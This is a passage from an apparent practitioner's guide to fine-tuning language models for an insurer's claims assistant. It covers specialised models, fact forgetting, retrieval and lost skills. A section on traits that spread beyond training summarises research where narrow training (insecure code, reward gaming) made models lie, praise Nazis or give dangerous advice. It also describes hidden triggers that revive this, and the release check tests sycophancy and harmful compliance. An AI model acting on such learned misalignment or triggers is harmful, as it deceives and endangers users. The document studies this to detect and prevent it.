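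The medical model was wrong in 368 cases where the general model was right, and in 367 of those it had labelled an ordinary usage as jargon. It was also more confident than its accuracy justified. Keng and Sun found that the same internal components carried most of the relevant information in both models, but that the medical model gave more weight to those favouring "jargon". The result comes from one fine-tuned model, so it shows only that medical training can fail to teach medical words.

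Specialised models often beat their base models, but newer general models then overtake them. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the medical models MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1 8B improved on their base models by about 17 and 20 per cent, but the untuned Qwen3 8B had the highest average of all the models tested.

#### Law

The legal results depend heavily on the base model. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, trained a Llama 3 derivative on about 107 billion tokens, over half of it Taiwanese law, and then fine-tuned it on legal tasks. The model's accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 24.9 to 28.6 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 38.8 per cent without any of this training.

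The same researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral Nemo, which raised its bar exam score from 27.2 to 37.8 per cent but lowered its legal essay grade from 74.3 to 62.0. The essay test had only 40 questions, marked by GPT-4o, but a second adapted model's grade fell even further. Exam accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well a tuned model will draft a letter.

More recent legal models do better. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 14 billion weights, trained with both SFT and RL, can match general models four to five times their size. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a legal model with 8 billion weights that roughly matches much larger general models. Its developers left earlier legal models out of the comparison because those lagged so far behind.

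Legal models have mixed results against frontier models. On *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of drafting Chinese court judgments, LegalOne was competitive on criminal cases but often behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on civil and administrative ones. This may be because criminal judgments follow more uniform patterns, which a small model can learn more easily. On the same test, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.37 and 0.45 for two legal models built on outdated base models, and 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, a newly trained legal model beat Gemini on the use of legal provisions, by 0.689 to 0.644.

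Specialist models have more trouble with open-ended questions. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) marked answers to 649 legal questions against criteria written by legal experts. Most of the five legal models they tested scored lower than the general models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The case for specialising is strongest in a narrow field. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model trained only for labour law averaged 0.68 over twelve tasks, against 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. The general models included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which were already dated in 2026, so the specialised model's lead over a current general model may be smaller or gone.

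#### Finance

Financial models have a similar record. *FEVO* (2025) took a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights and put it through continued pretraining, then further stages of training. The resulting model scored highest on most of the paper's financial tests, ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and did better than a version without the continued pretraining. This is good evidence that training on enough domain text can add usable knowledge.

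Other comparisons are less encouraging. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested how well models predict share price reactions to company filings. Finance models as a group did slightly better than general ones over one period and no better over another, and general Qwen models scored highest on every main measure. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a finance model built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.8 per cent at finding errors in financial documents, which was better than its base model, but the general Qwen3 8B scored 40.0 per cent. The finance model had been trained on related tasks such as answering questions and summarising, but little of that training seems to have carried over.

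*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a family of finance models, acknowledges that such models often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models appears. Across all three fields, a specialised model tends to beat its own base on tasks close to its training and to lose to a newer or larger general model on most others. Newer frontier models have come out since these comparisons, so specialised models that keep the same base have probably fallen further behind. Specialising still makes sense for a narrow, stable task or where the organisation has to run a small model itself. Otherwise, the relevant comparison for a buyer is with the best general model it could use, given a good prompt and the relevant documents.

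### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know can make it forget facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in 2024, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigates why it happens. The paper uses "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before the training.

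To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question 20 times, each time with a different random set of worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was, and discarded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a country or the language of a book, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

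The main model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, learned in two stages. During the first one or two epochs (passes through the training set), it learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training with only known facts to find out whether fine-tuning itself was the cause. They also tried training only some of the model's layers. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

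| Training | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, known and new facts | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only, known and new facts | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

When the training examples contained no new facts, the model retained almost everything, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, and it retained the held-out facts. That would suit an organisation that wants to train how a model answers, using examples that include some unfamiliar facts it would rather the model didn't learn.

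#### Self-distillation

When the new facts are wanted, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". The model then trains on all the facts with an extra term in its loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss on the training answers. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same text, and λ, set to 1, is the weight on L_distill.

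A small calculation shows how a model can still learn under this restraint. Suppose the training answer is "Greece" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.05. The ordinary loss alone would push the probability towards 1. In the simplest version of the combined loss, the lowest total comes halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, which puts "Greece" at (1 + 0.05)/2, or 0.525. It is now the model's first choice, while the alternatives keep the same proportions to one another as before. (The researchers also sharpened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which changes the exact figure.)

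With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary training, ending less than 1.5 points behind. LoRA adapters and penalties on changes to the weights left held-out accuracy between 78 and 84 per cent, compared with 91 for self-distillation.

Self-distillation also worked on ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally. After training on 15,000 such examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. Self-distillation did not reduce answer quality, as judged by another language model. Attention-only training lowered factual accuracy by only 0.9 points but improved the answers less.

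#### Why similar names interfere

The forgetting may happen because a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to guess, or because it has limited room and new facts push out old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

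The model learned every invented fact, whether the names were realistic or random identifiers. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many facts it learned. If the model had simply learned to guess, or had run out of capacity, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Each place corresponds to a list of numbers inside the model. When training teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as an answer for another place changes by roughly

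Δs = η × a × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ measures how much the two places' lists of numbers overlap. Milan overlaps heavily with Bergadena, so "Greece" also gains for Milan, and after enough such facts it may overtake "Italy". A random identifier overlaps much less with a real city, so little of the change reaches Milan.

A graded version of the test supports this. Replacing one or two parts of each invented name with random characters made it less similar to real cities and reduced forgetting from 10.3 points to 7.2 and 3.8, respectively. Fully random identifiers caused 2.1 points of forgetting. The formula predicts the order of these results but not their size. All the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. The theory also implies that a model should forget less if it uses longer lists of numbers or holds its old facts more firmly,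 but nobody has shown how much this protects a frontier model.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mixture of facts also matters. They trained models on invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university or year of birth. The damage was worst when every example of one type was new to the model, even if there were few of them. In one experiment, this cut accuracy on known facts of the same type by more than half. The trained models paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. An insurer's training set could easily be like this, because no model already knows any customer's excess.

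Ordinary training data can also contain facts that a model has not learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in a common instruction dataset into single claims and tested Qwen3 4B on each. The model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that required factual knowledge. After the researchers removed those claims and trained the model on the rest, Wikipedia supported 56 per cent of the claims in its biographies of real people, up from 36 per cent with the original answers. However, the model declined 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4, and it made about half as many correct claims in total. That would be a serious drawback in a general chatbot, but the insurer wants its assistant to decline to guess, because the assistant can look up the answer.

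### Learned facts that the model cannot produce

A model may fail to give a fact when asked for it, even if training has stored that fact in the weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both copies could complete that sentence almost perfectly. They differed only in their earlier training on other countries, which used statements alone for one copy and five forms, including questions and commands, for the other.

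The researchers then tested both copies on a form that neither had seen, a list entry reading "- Capital of X:". The copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other gave it 97.7 per cent of the time. Training the failing copy four times as long on the same statements made no difference, so it had not failed because it learned the facts too weakly.

The last few words before the answer mattered most. In a related experiment with several kinds of fact, ending the list entry with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 per cent. The earlier training taught a way of responding to a kind of request, and this carried over even when the facts in that training were false. After training that paired every country with the wrong capital, the copy still retrieved the new capitals in 68 per cent of cases, averaged over two unfamiliar forms, compared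 with 1 per cent after training on statements alone.

These models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and most commercial models have already had extensive chat training on questions of every kind, so a commercial model is unlikely to fail completely. But even the copy with varied training gave the right answer only 16.5 per cent of the time after "X's capital is". If the insurer trains a model on the sentence "The excess for escape of water is £250", it can't assume the model will give that figure when a customer asks "How much of this do I have to pay myself?" It would need to train each fact in many phrasings and test it in others.

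### Retrieval against training on facts

Retrieval avoids that difficulty because the fact is in the prompt when the model answers. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared retrieval directly with specialised training. Models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones), either from memory or with abstracts of the earlier studies in the prompt. Three other language models marked the conclusions out of 5, and their marks agreed well with those of people with medical or biological training.

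| Model | From memory | With five abstracts per search | With all the relevant abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma 27B (medically trained) | 2.17 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.16 |

Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81, about twice the 0.40 that medical training added when the models worked from memory. When both models had all the relevant abstracts, MedGemma's lead shrank to 0.14, within the margin of error. The lead was still 0.31 when the software had to search for abstracts among 25,000, so specialised training may help a model cope with imperfect search results. The study's design favours retrieval somewhat, because Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model could infer from the abstracts.

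Retrieval also has a serious weakness, because a model can repeat errors in the text it is given. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, every model, including the medically trained MedGemma, wrote a coherent conclusion from the false evidence, and all the scores fell to about 1. If the insurer's document store contains obsolete policy wording, the assistant will probably repeat it confidently.

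Accuracy is only one of the differences. The others follow from where the fact is stored.

| Need | Fact in the weights | Fact in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Train again, and check that the old value no longer appears | Replace the document |
| Deletion | Remove the whole adapter, or retrain from an earlier version without the fact | Delete the document and its entry in the search index |
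| Citing a source | The weights keep no record of where a fact came from, so the model may invent a reference | The software can show which passage it supplied |

The test with copies of Wikipedia from different years showed how completely replacing the store can change a system's answers. Deleting a fact from the weights is harder than deleting it from a store, because training spreads each fact over many numbers that also serve other purposes. An insurer that had trained a model on a former customer's details would therefore find it very difficult to erase them on request. A link to a source passage doesn't guarantee that the reply follows from it, but it shows what the model received, and a handler can compare the two in seconds.

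Research on training supports the same advice. Becker and colleagues call SFT a poor way to add knowledge and prefer retrieval or continued pretraining. In their November study, Doll and colleagues recommend combining continued pretraining with retrieval where factual precision matters most, because the training mainly teaches the model to sound like a specialist.

### The language of claims and the terms of the policy

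The insurer has too many facts to train into the model, and they change too often. If it has 400,000 policies with 30 terms each, that makes 12 million facts. If 2 per cent of them change each month, 240,000 would be out of date before the next month's training. Learning ten-digit policy numbers might do little harm to the model's general knowledge, since they resemble random identifiers. But product names such as "Home Plus" and "Home Extra" overlap, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that this would lead the model to confuse one policy's terms with another's.

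The software should therefore use the policy number to fetch the version in force on the date of loss and pass the relevant clauses to the assistant, subject to the access checks described earlier. If this customer's pipe burst on 1 December and the policy renewed on 2 December with a higher excess, the latest version is the wrong one. A search for similar text could easily return it, with nothing to alert the assistant to the error.

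For the language of claims, a current general model with a short glossary is still the place to start. If the insurer needs a small model on its own machines, the next step is SFT on good claim notes that spell out the handlers' reasoning where the decision isn't obvious. Continued pretraining would be worth considering only for an insurer that has hundreds of millions of tokens of its own text or works in a language that available models handle badly.

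As with the house-style examples, the policy terms should go in the request, so that the model learns to read them instead of reciting them. Some examples should omit the relevant clause, and the reply should say that the excess isn't in the documents supplied and pass the question to a handler. Using few training passes also helps, since Kaplan's model had learned the format after one or two passes and forgot other things later.

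The insurer should test the language and the facts separately, because a wrong figure is easy to miss in a fluent note. Handlers can judge whether a note reads like a colleague's work, while software compares the amounts and dates with the policy. The insurer can also change the excess in the supplied document from £250 to £275 in 50 test requests. If the reply still gives £250, the model is taking the figure from its training rather than the document.

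## Limiting and detecting over-specialisation

Suppose the insurer has trained an adapter on 300 approved replies, and its editors prefer the result to the prompted model. The adapter also changes how the model responds to everything else. The tuned model might get worse at adding up repair costs, start a claim record with a friendly greeting, open every reply with the same sentence, or agree too readily with a customer's account of the damage. These are forms of over-specialisation, in which training for one narrow behaviour harms or changes others, and so are weakened refusals and forgotten facts. Editors who compare replies only for style may miss most of this, so the insurer has to test for it separately.

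### Losing other skills

Fine-tuning can damage unrelated skills because the loss measures performance only on the training examples. If a change to the weights improves claims replies but makes the model worse at long division, the loss does not penalise the decline.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training Llama 2 7B on code or maths lowered its scores on common-sense and school science questions. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining on Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 per cent of programming problems and averaged 54.5 per cent on these questions. The model trained with a rank-256 LoRA adapter solved only 22.4 per cent of the programming problems but averaged 61.7 per cent on the other questions.

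With supervised fine-tuning on coding exercises, an adapter of that rank matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. With maths exercises, it forgot only slightly less. After 16 passes through the data, the adapter scored 56.7 per cent on the unrelated questions and the fully fine-tuned model scored 55.9 per cent.

Forgetting generally increased with longer training, which is the main argument for stopping early. The fully fine-tuned maths model solved 64.1 per cent of its problems after two passes through the training data and peaked at 64.2 per cent after four. Stopping after two would have lowered its peak score by 0.1 percentage points and avoided any forgetting caused by the later passes. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did not reduce forgetting in the coding experiment.

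#### Adapters and learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning, using the rate at which each method learned the new skill best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the maths experiment with a range of rates and found instead that, for any adapter, there was a fully fine-tuned version of the model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also learns and forgets less at a lower learning rate, so Biderman and colleagues' result partly reflected their choice of rate.

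This result depends on using the same optimiser as in pretraining. The optimiser is the rule that turns the calculated direction of change into a change in the weights. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with a different optimiser, the model forgot more for the same gain in skill. A company that tunes someone else's model should check which optimiser the developer used, if that has been published.

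Other comparisons of adapters with full fine-tuning had mixed results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that adapters forgot less even when both methods had learned the training task equally well, though they could forget more at high learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned 168 new answers on a general knowledge test with either method. It lost 188 old answers with full fine-tuning and 176 with an adapter. On medical exam questions, it lost 264 with full fine-tuning and 286 with an adapter.

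Changing the type of adapter may not help much either. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six types and found that plain LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalised changes likely to harm earlier skills, which preserved about four points of accuracy on those skills.

The insurer may still prefer an adapter for its convenience, but it shouldn't assume that using an adapter protects the model's other skills. It could train at two or three learning rates and save several versions from each run. Among the versions that write well enough in the house style, it should keep the one that has lost the least of its other skills.

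#### Learning from the model's own answers

The source of the training answers also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). They tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as RL improved the new skill. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in maths.

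They looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model had forgotten. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's on the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln( p₀(y) / p(y) )

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, p(y) is the tuned model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In a toy experiment with images, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

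RL tends to keep the divergence low, as a small example shows. Suppose the original model gives good replies A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and bad reply C a probability of 0.4. RL that rewards A and B equally might end at 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so A is still five times as likely as B. SFT on the work of a handler who always wrote B might end at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Both tuned models give a good reply nine times in ten, but the divergence is 0.31 after RL and 1.49 after SFT, because SFT has also moved probability from A to B.

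RL trains a model on its own answers and also makes bad ones less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they let the model write answers and trained it only on the correct ones, it forgot roughly as little as with ordinary RL. Penalising wrong answers written by another model caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from using the model's own answers. The researchers also found that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved old skills as well as RL did.

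The insurer could use this without running RL. It could put its style guide and sample replies in the prompt, have the original model write several replies to each message, and let editors keep the good ones. It would then train the model on those replies without the guide. This should disturb the model less than training on handlers' replies, but it can teach only a style that the prompt can produce. The editors should also watch for repeated phrases, because reusing a model's own answers helped spread OpenAI's goblins. Self-distillation, which Kaplan and colleagues used to protect facts, also limits how far the model's probabilities move. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models, so the size of the benefit for those models is unknown.

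### Rigid formats and prompts

A model can keep a skill but be unable to show it because it answers everything in its training format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, demonstrated this with mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on RTE, a task in which the model says whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90 per cent of its answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99 per cent of its answers to requests for a German translation were too.

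To find out when the model learned the format, the researchers shuffled the training labels so they no longer matched the sentences. Training on these labels could teach the model to write "True" or "False", but not which answer was right. At the first step, real and shuffled labels pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model had learned the format first and then started to learn the task.

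ProMoT limits over-specialisation by fine-tuning in two stages. The first trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable lists of numbers placed before the input, while the model's weights stay frozen. Because the format is easy to learn, the soft prompt captures most of it. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the weights with it still attached. Removing the soft prompt for other tasks also removes much of the format.

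The table shows results with one worked example in the prompt for every task except RTE. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation. The tasks use different scoring methods, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Before training | Trained on RTE | ProMoT on RTE | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
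| A similar task with fixed labels (CB) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 80.4 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| English-to-German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

ProMoT preserved the trivia and summary scores with no loss on RTE. The order of the stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the trivia score fell to 0.8. Mixing in translation protected trivia answers almost as well as ProMoT but did little for summaries. A mixture may therefore protect some kinds of output much better than others.

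mT5 had no chat training, and a current chat model is unlikely to collapse so completely. A milder version is still plausible, such as a tuned assistant that adds "Thanks for getting in touch" to an internal damage summary. The insurer can guard against this by including records, tables and internal notes in the training set, each in its normal format. The original model can write most of them. If only customer replies need the house style, the software could instead attach the adapter for those replies and leave it off for everything else.

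#### Depending on the training prompt

A tuned model can also come to depend on the wording of its training prompt. Nowak and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt for models they had fine-tuned to classify app updates. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed and incorrect labels and has a maximum of 1.

| Prompt given to the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Nano | F1 |
|---|---|
| The training prompt | 0.710 |
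| With a few worked examples | 0.650 |
| With worked examples of valid and invalid reasoning | 0.649 |
| With an instruction to think step by step | 0.593 |
| With a written chain of reasoning | 0.554 |

Adding one general instruction to think step by step lowered the model's score by 0.117, although this seems harmless and sometimes helps untuned models. The larger GPT-4.1 models were much less sensitive, and some of the changed prompts slightly improved their scores. Nano's scores also fell in a second task, on product reviews, but by less. Even the worst result above was better than the untuned Nano's 0.440 with the original prompt.

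After fine-tuning a small model, the insurer should treat its system prompt as part of the trained product and repeat the tests whenever someone edits it. It can also vary the prompt's wording across the training examples. Lv and colleagues' results with altered tool descriptions suggest this would help, though they didn't test altered prompts. A simple way to check whether the model depends on the prompt's exact wording is to run the same 100 messages under the training prompt and under three reasonable rewrites of it.

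### Less variety in answers

Many requests have several good answers, but a training set usually gives only one, so training makes the others less likely. Suppose the original model opens a reply in one of four ways, each with probability 0.25. Two replies to the same message would then share an opening 25 per cent of the time. If training raises the probability of one opening to 0.85 and lowers the others to 0.05 each, two replies would share an opening 73 per cent of the time.

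Biderman and colleagues looked for this effect by having their coding models attempt each programming problem 50 times. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, among both right and wrong answers, and the adapter fell in between. The measure is rough because it counted programs as distinct even if they differed only in spacing. In a related test, full fine-tuning beat the adapter when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but the adapter caught up once both had 64, which would fit with the fully fine-tuned model producing more repeated solutions.

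Less variety can be better. The insurer wants the same claim record every time, and a house style exists partly to make replies more alike. Variety matters more when a handler asks for three drafts to choose from, or when a customer who writes twice would otherwise get the same sentence of sympathy.

The training set is the best place to correct the problem. If it contains two replies to the same message equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. The insurer could include several approved replies for its most common messages and count how often each opening appears. Fewer passes through the data should also help, since later passes push the model closer to the exact wording of its examples. To test for lost variety, the insurer can generate 50 replies to each of 20 messages and measure how often two replies share their first sentence. Counting exact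 duplicates would miss most of the repetition, because longer replies nearly always differ somewhere.

### Traits that spread beyond the training data

Training can also change a model's character in ways that don't appear in the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on ordinary programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, though users had not asked for it and were not warned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The models' score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell to 47.4 per cent.

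Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also produced the effect by training GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming a scoring system. They produced it again with examples of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with popular tastes. An organisation therefore can't rule out the spread of traits by checking that every training example is harmless.

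Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training made models answer some test questions much worse than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A test with only a few questions could therefore miss the problem or exaggerate it.

#### Diluting the bad examples

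Mixing bad data with a lot of good data makes the resulting misalignment harder to see but doesn't necessarily remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and no more than about 2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

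They then added a system prompt telling the models to format each answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. When 20 per cent of the training set was insecure code, this raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. At 90 per cent insecure code, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the training set.

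Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat could pass the standard questions but still fail when the prompt contained a hint of code. A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

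Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and few companies would deliberately train on poisonous recipes. But bad examples usually make up a small minority of real data, as they did here. The insurer should therefore look for bad examples before it trains, and run some of its tests on messages that closely resemble its training data.

#### Training under an instruction

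Sometimes a training set contains a trait that its owner doesn't want but can't easily remove. Inoculation prompting gives each training example an instruction to show that trait, then omits the instruction when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

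The likely explanation is that training pushes less on a token that is already probable. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push on it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training with the instruction would therefore do little to change how the model behaves without it.

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow tasks. The instruction had to describe the trait, since a similar one that said only that the model wrote code for users had no effect. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also made the model somewhat worse at learning to use capitals, so the method can weaken a wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

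Inoculation can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training, and every related cue it tested increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers were the prompts whose internal activity in the model was most similar to the training instruction's. Developers with access to the weights could use this similarity to choose their test prompts.

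Newer versions of inoculation leak less of the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a more selective form, which leaked less than the ordinary form in all 36 comparisons; the difference was statistically significant in 33. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the written label with a trained token that users can't type. When the label was typed into a prompt, models trained with the written label gave misaligned answers in 12 to 32 per cent of cases, while models trained with the token did so in at most 8 per cent. However, the token also weakened the wanted behaviour in one of the three models.

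The insurer might consider inoculation if many of its approved replies apologise too much. It could add "You apologise repeatedly" to those examples during training and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. But 300 replies are few enough for an editor to correct by hand, which removes the fault without leaving an instruction that can trigger it.

#### Behavioural couplings

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, showed how training one behaviour can bring out another that is absent from the training examples. They first trained two open models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discouraged people from having human friends. This stage had almost no visible effect on the models' behaviour.

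They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style. Across three characters and two models, the other behaviour also appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to questions designed to reveal it. Models that had the second training without the documents never showed it.

The link was specific. When Hahm and colleagues trained one of the models on a similar behaviour instead, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers. Links from separate documents could also combine. The researchers added a second set of documents, about a character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training only the rubber-duck style then produced whisky recommendations in 64 per cent of relevant answers, although no document mentioned both the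 style and whisky.

Training the model in advance not to discourage friendships kept that behaviour at zero, but this works only for couplings that someone has already found. The experiment doesn't show how common such couplings are in commercial models, because its documents were synthetic and made each coupling unusually plain.

One known coupling concerns the insurer directly. Training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), according to a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Hahm and colleagues. A warm claims assistant might accept a customer's statement that the policy covers gradual leaks when it doesn't. The insurer can test for this with messages that confidently misstate the policy.

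### A release check for the insurer

The release check compares the tuned model with the original model using the insurer's best prompt. Each model should run with the system prompt it would use in service, and the insurer should set its pass marks before it sees any results. It should test the exact weights it plans to release, because another training run on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently.

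Suppose the results were as follows.

| Test | Size | Prompted original | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on theft and subsidence, topics kept out of training: editors' preference | 200 pairs | 32% | 68% |
| House style appears in records, tables or internal notes | 100 requests | 1 | 9 |
| Arithmetic, reading and instruction following | 2,000 questions | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 300 requests | 2 | 9 |
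| Harmless requests declined | 300 requests | 6 | 8 |
| Customer's false statement accepted | 100 messages | 12 | 21 |
| Two replies to one message share an opening | 20 messages, 50 replies each | 22% | 71% |

The tuned model has clearly learned the style and can use it on new topics. But it also uses the style where the insurer doesn't want it, answers harmful requests and agrees with false statements more often, and repeats itself. The insurer should not release this version, even though its editors preferred it in more than two thirds of the pairs.

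Some of the test messages should look like the training data, given how Dubiński and colleagues' models failed. For example, a test message could contain a harmful request in the middle of a genuine-sounding claim. The over-refusal test should also include genuine claims with alarming details, such as a poisoned pet.

#### How small a change the tests can show

The general skills test is much larger than the others because small losses are hard to detect. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in its score, is

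SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

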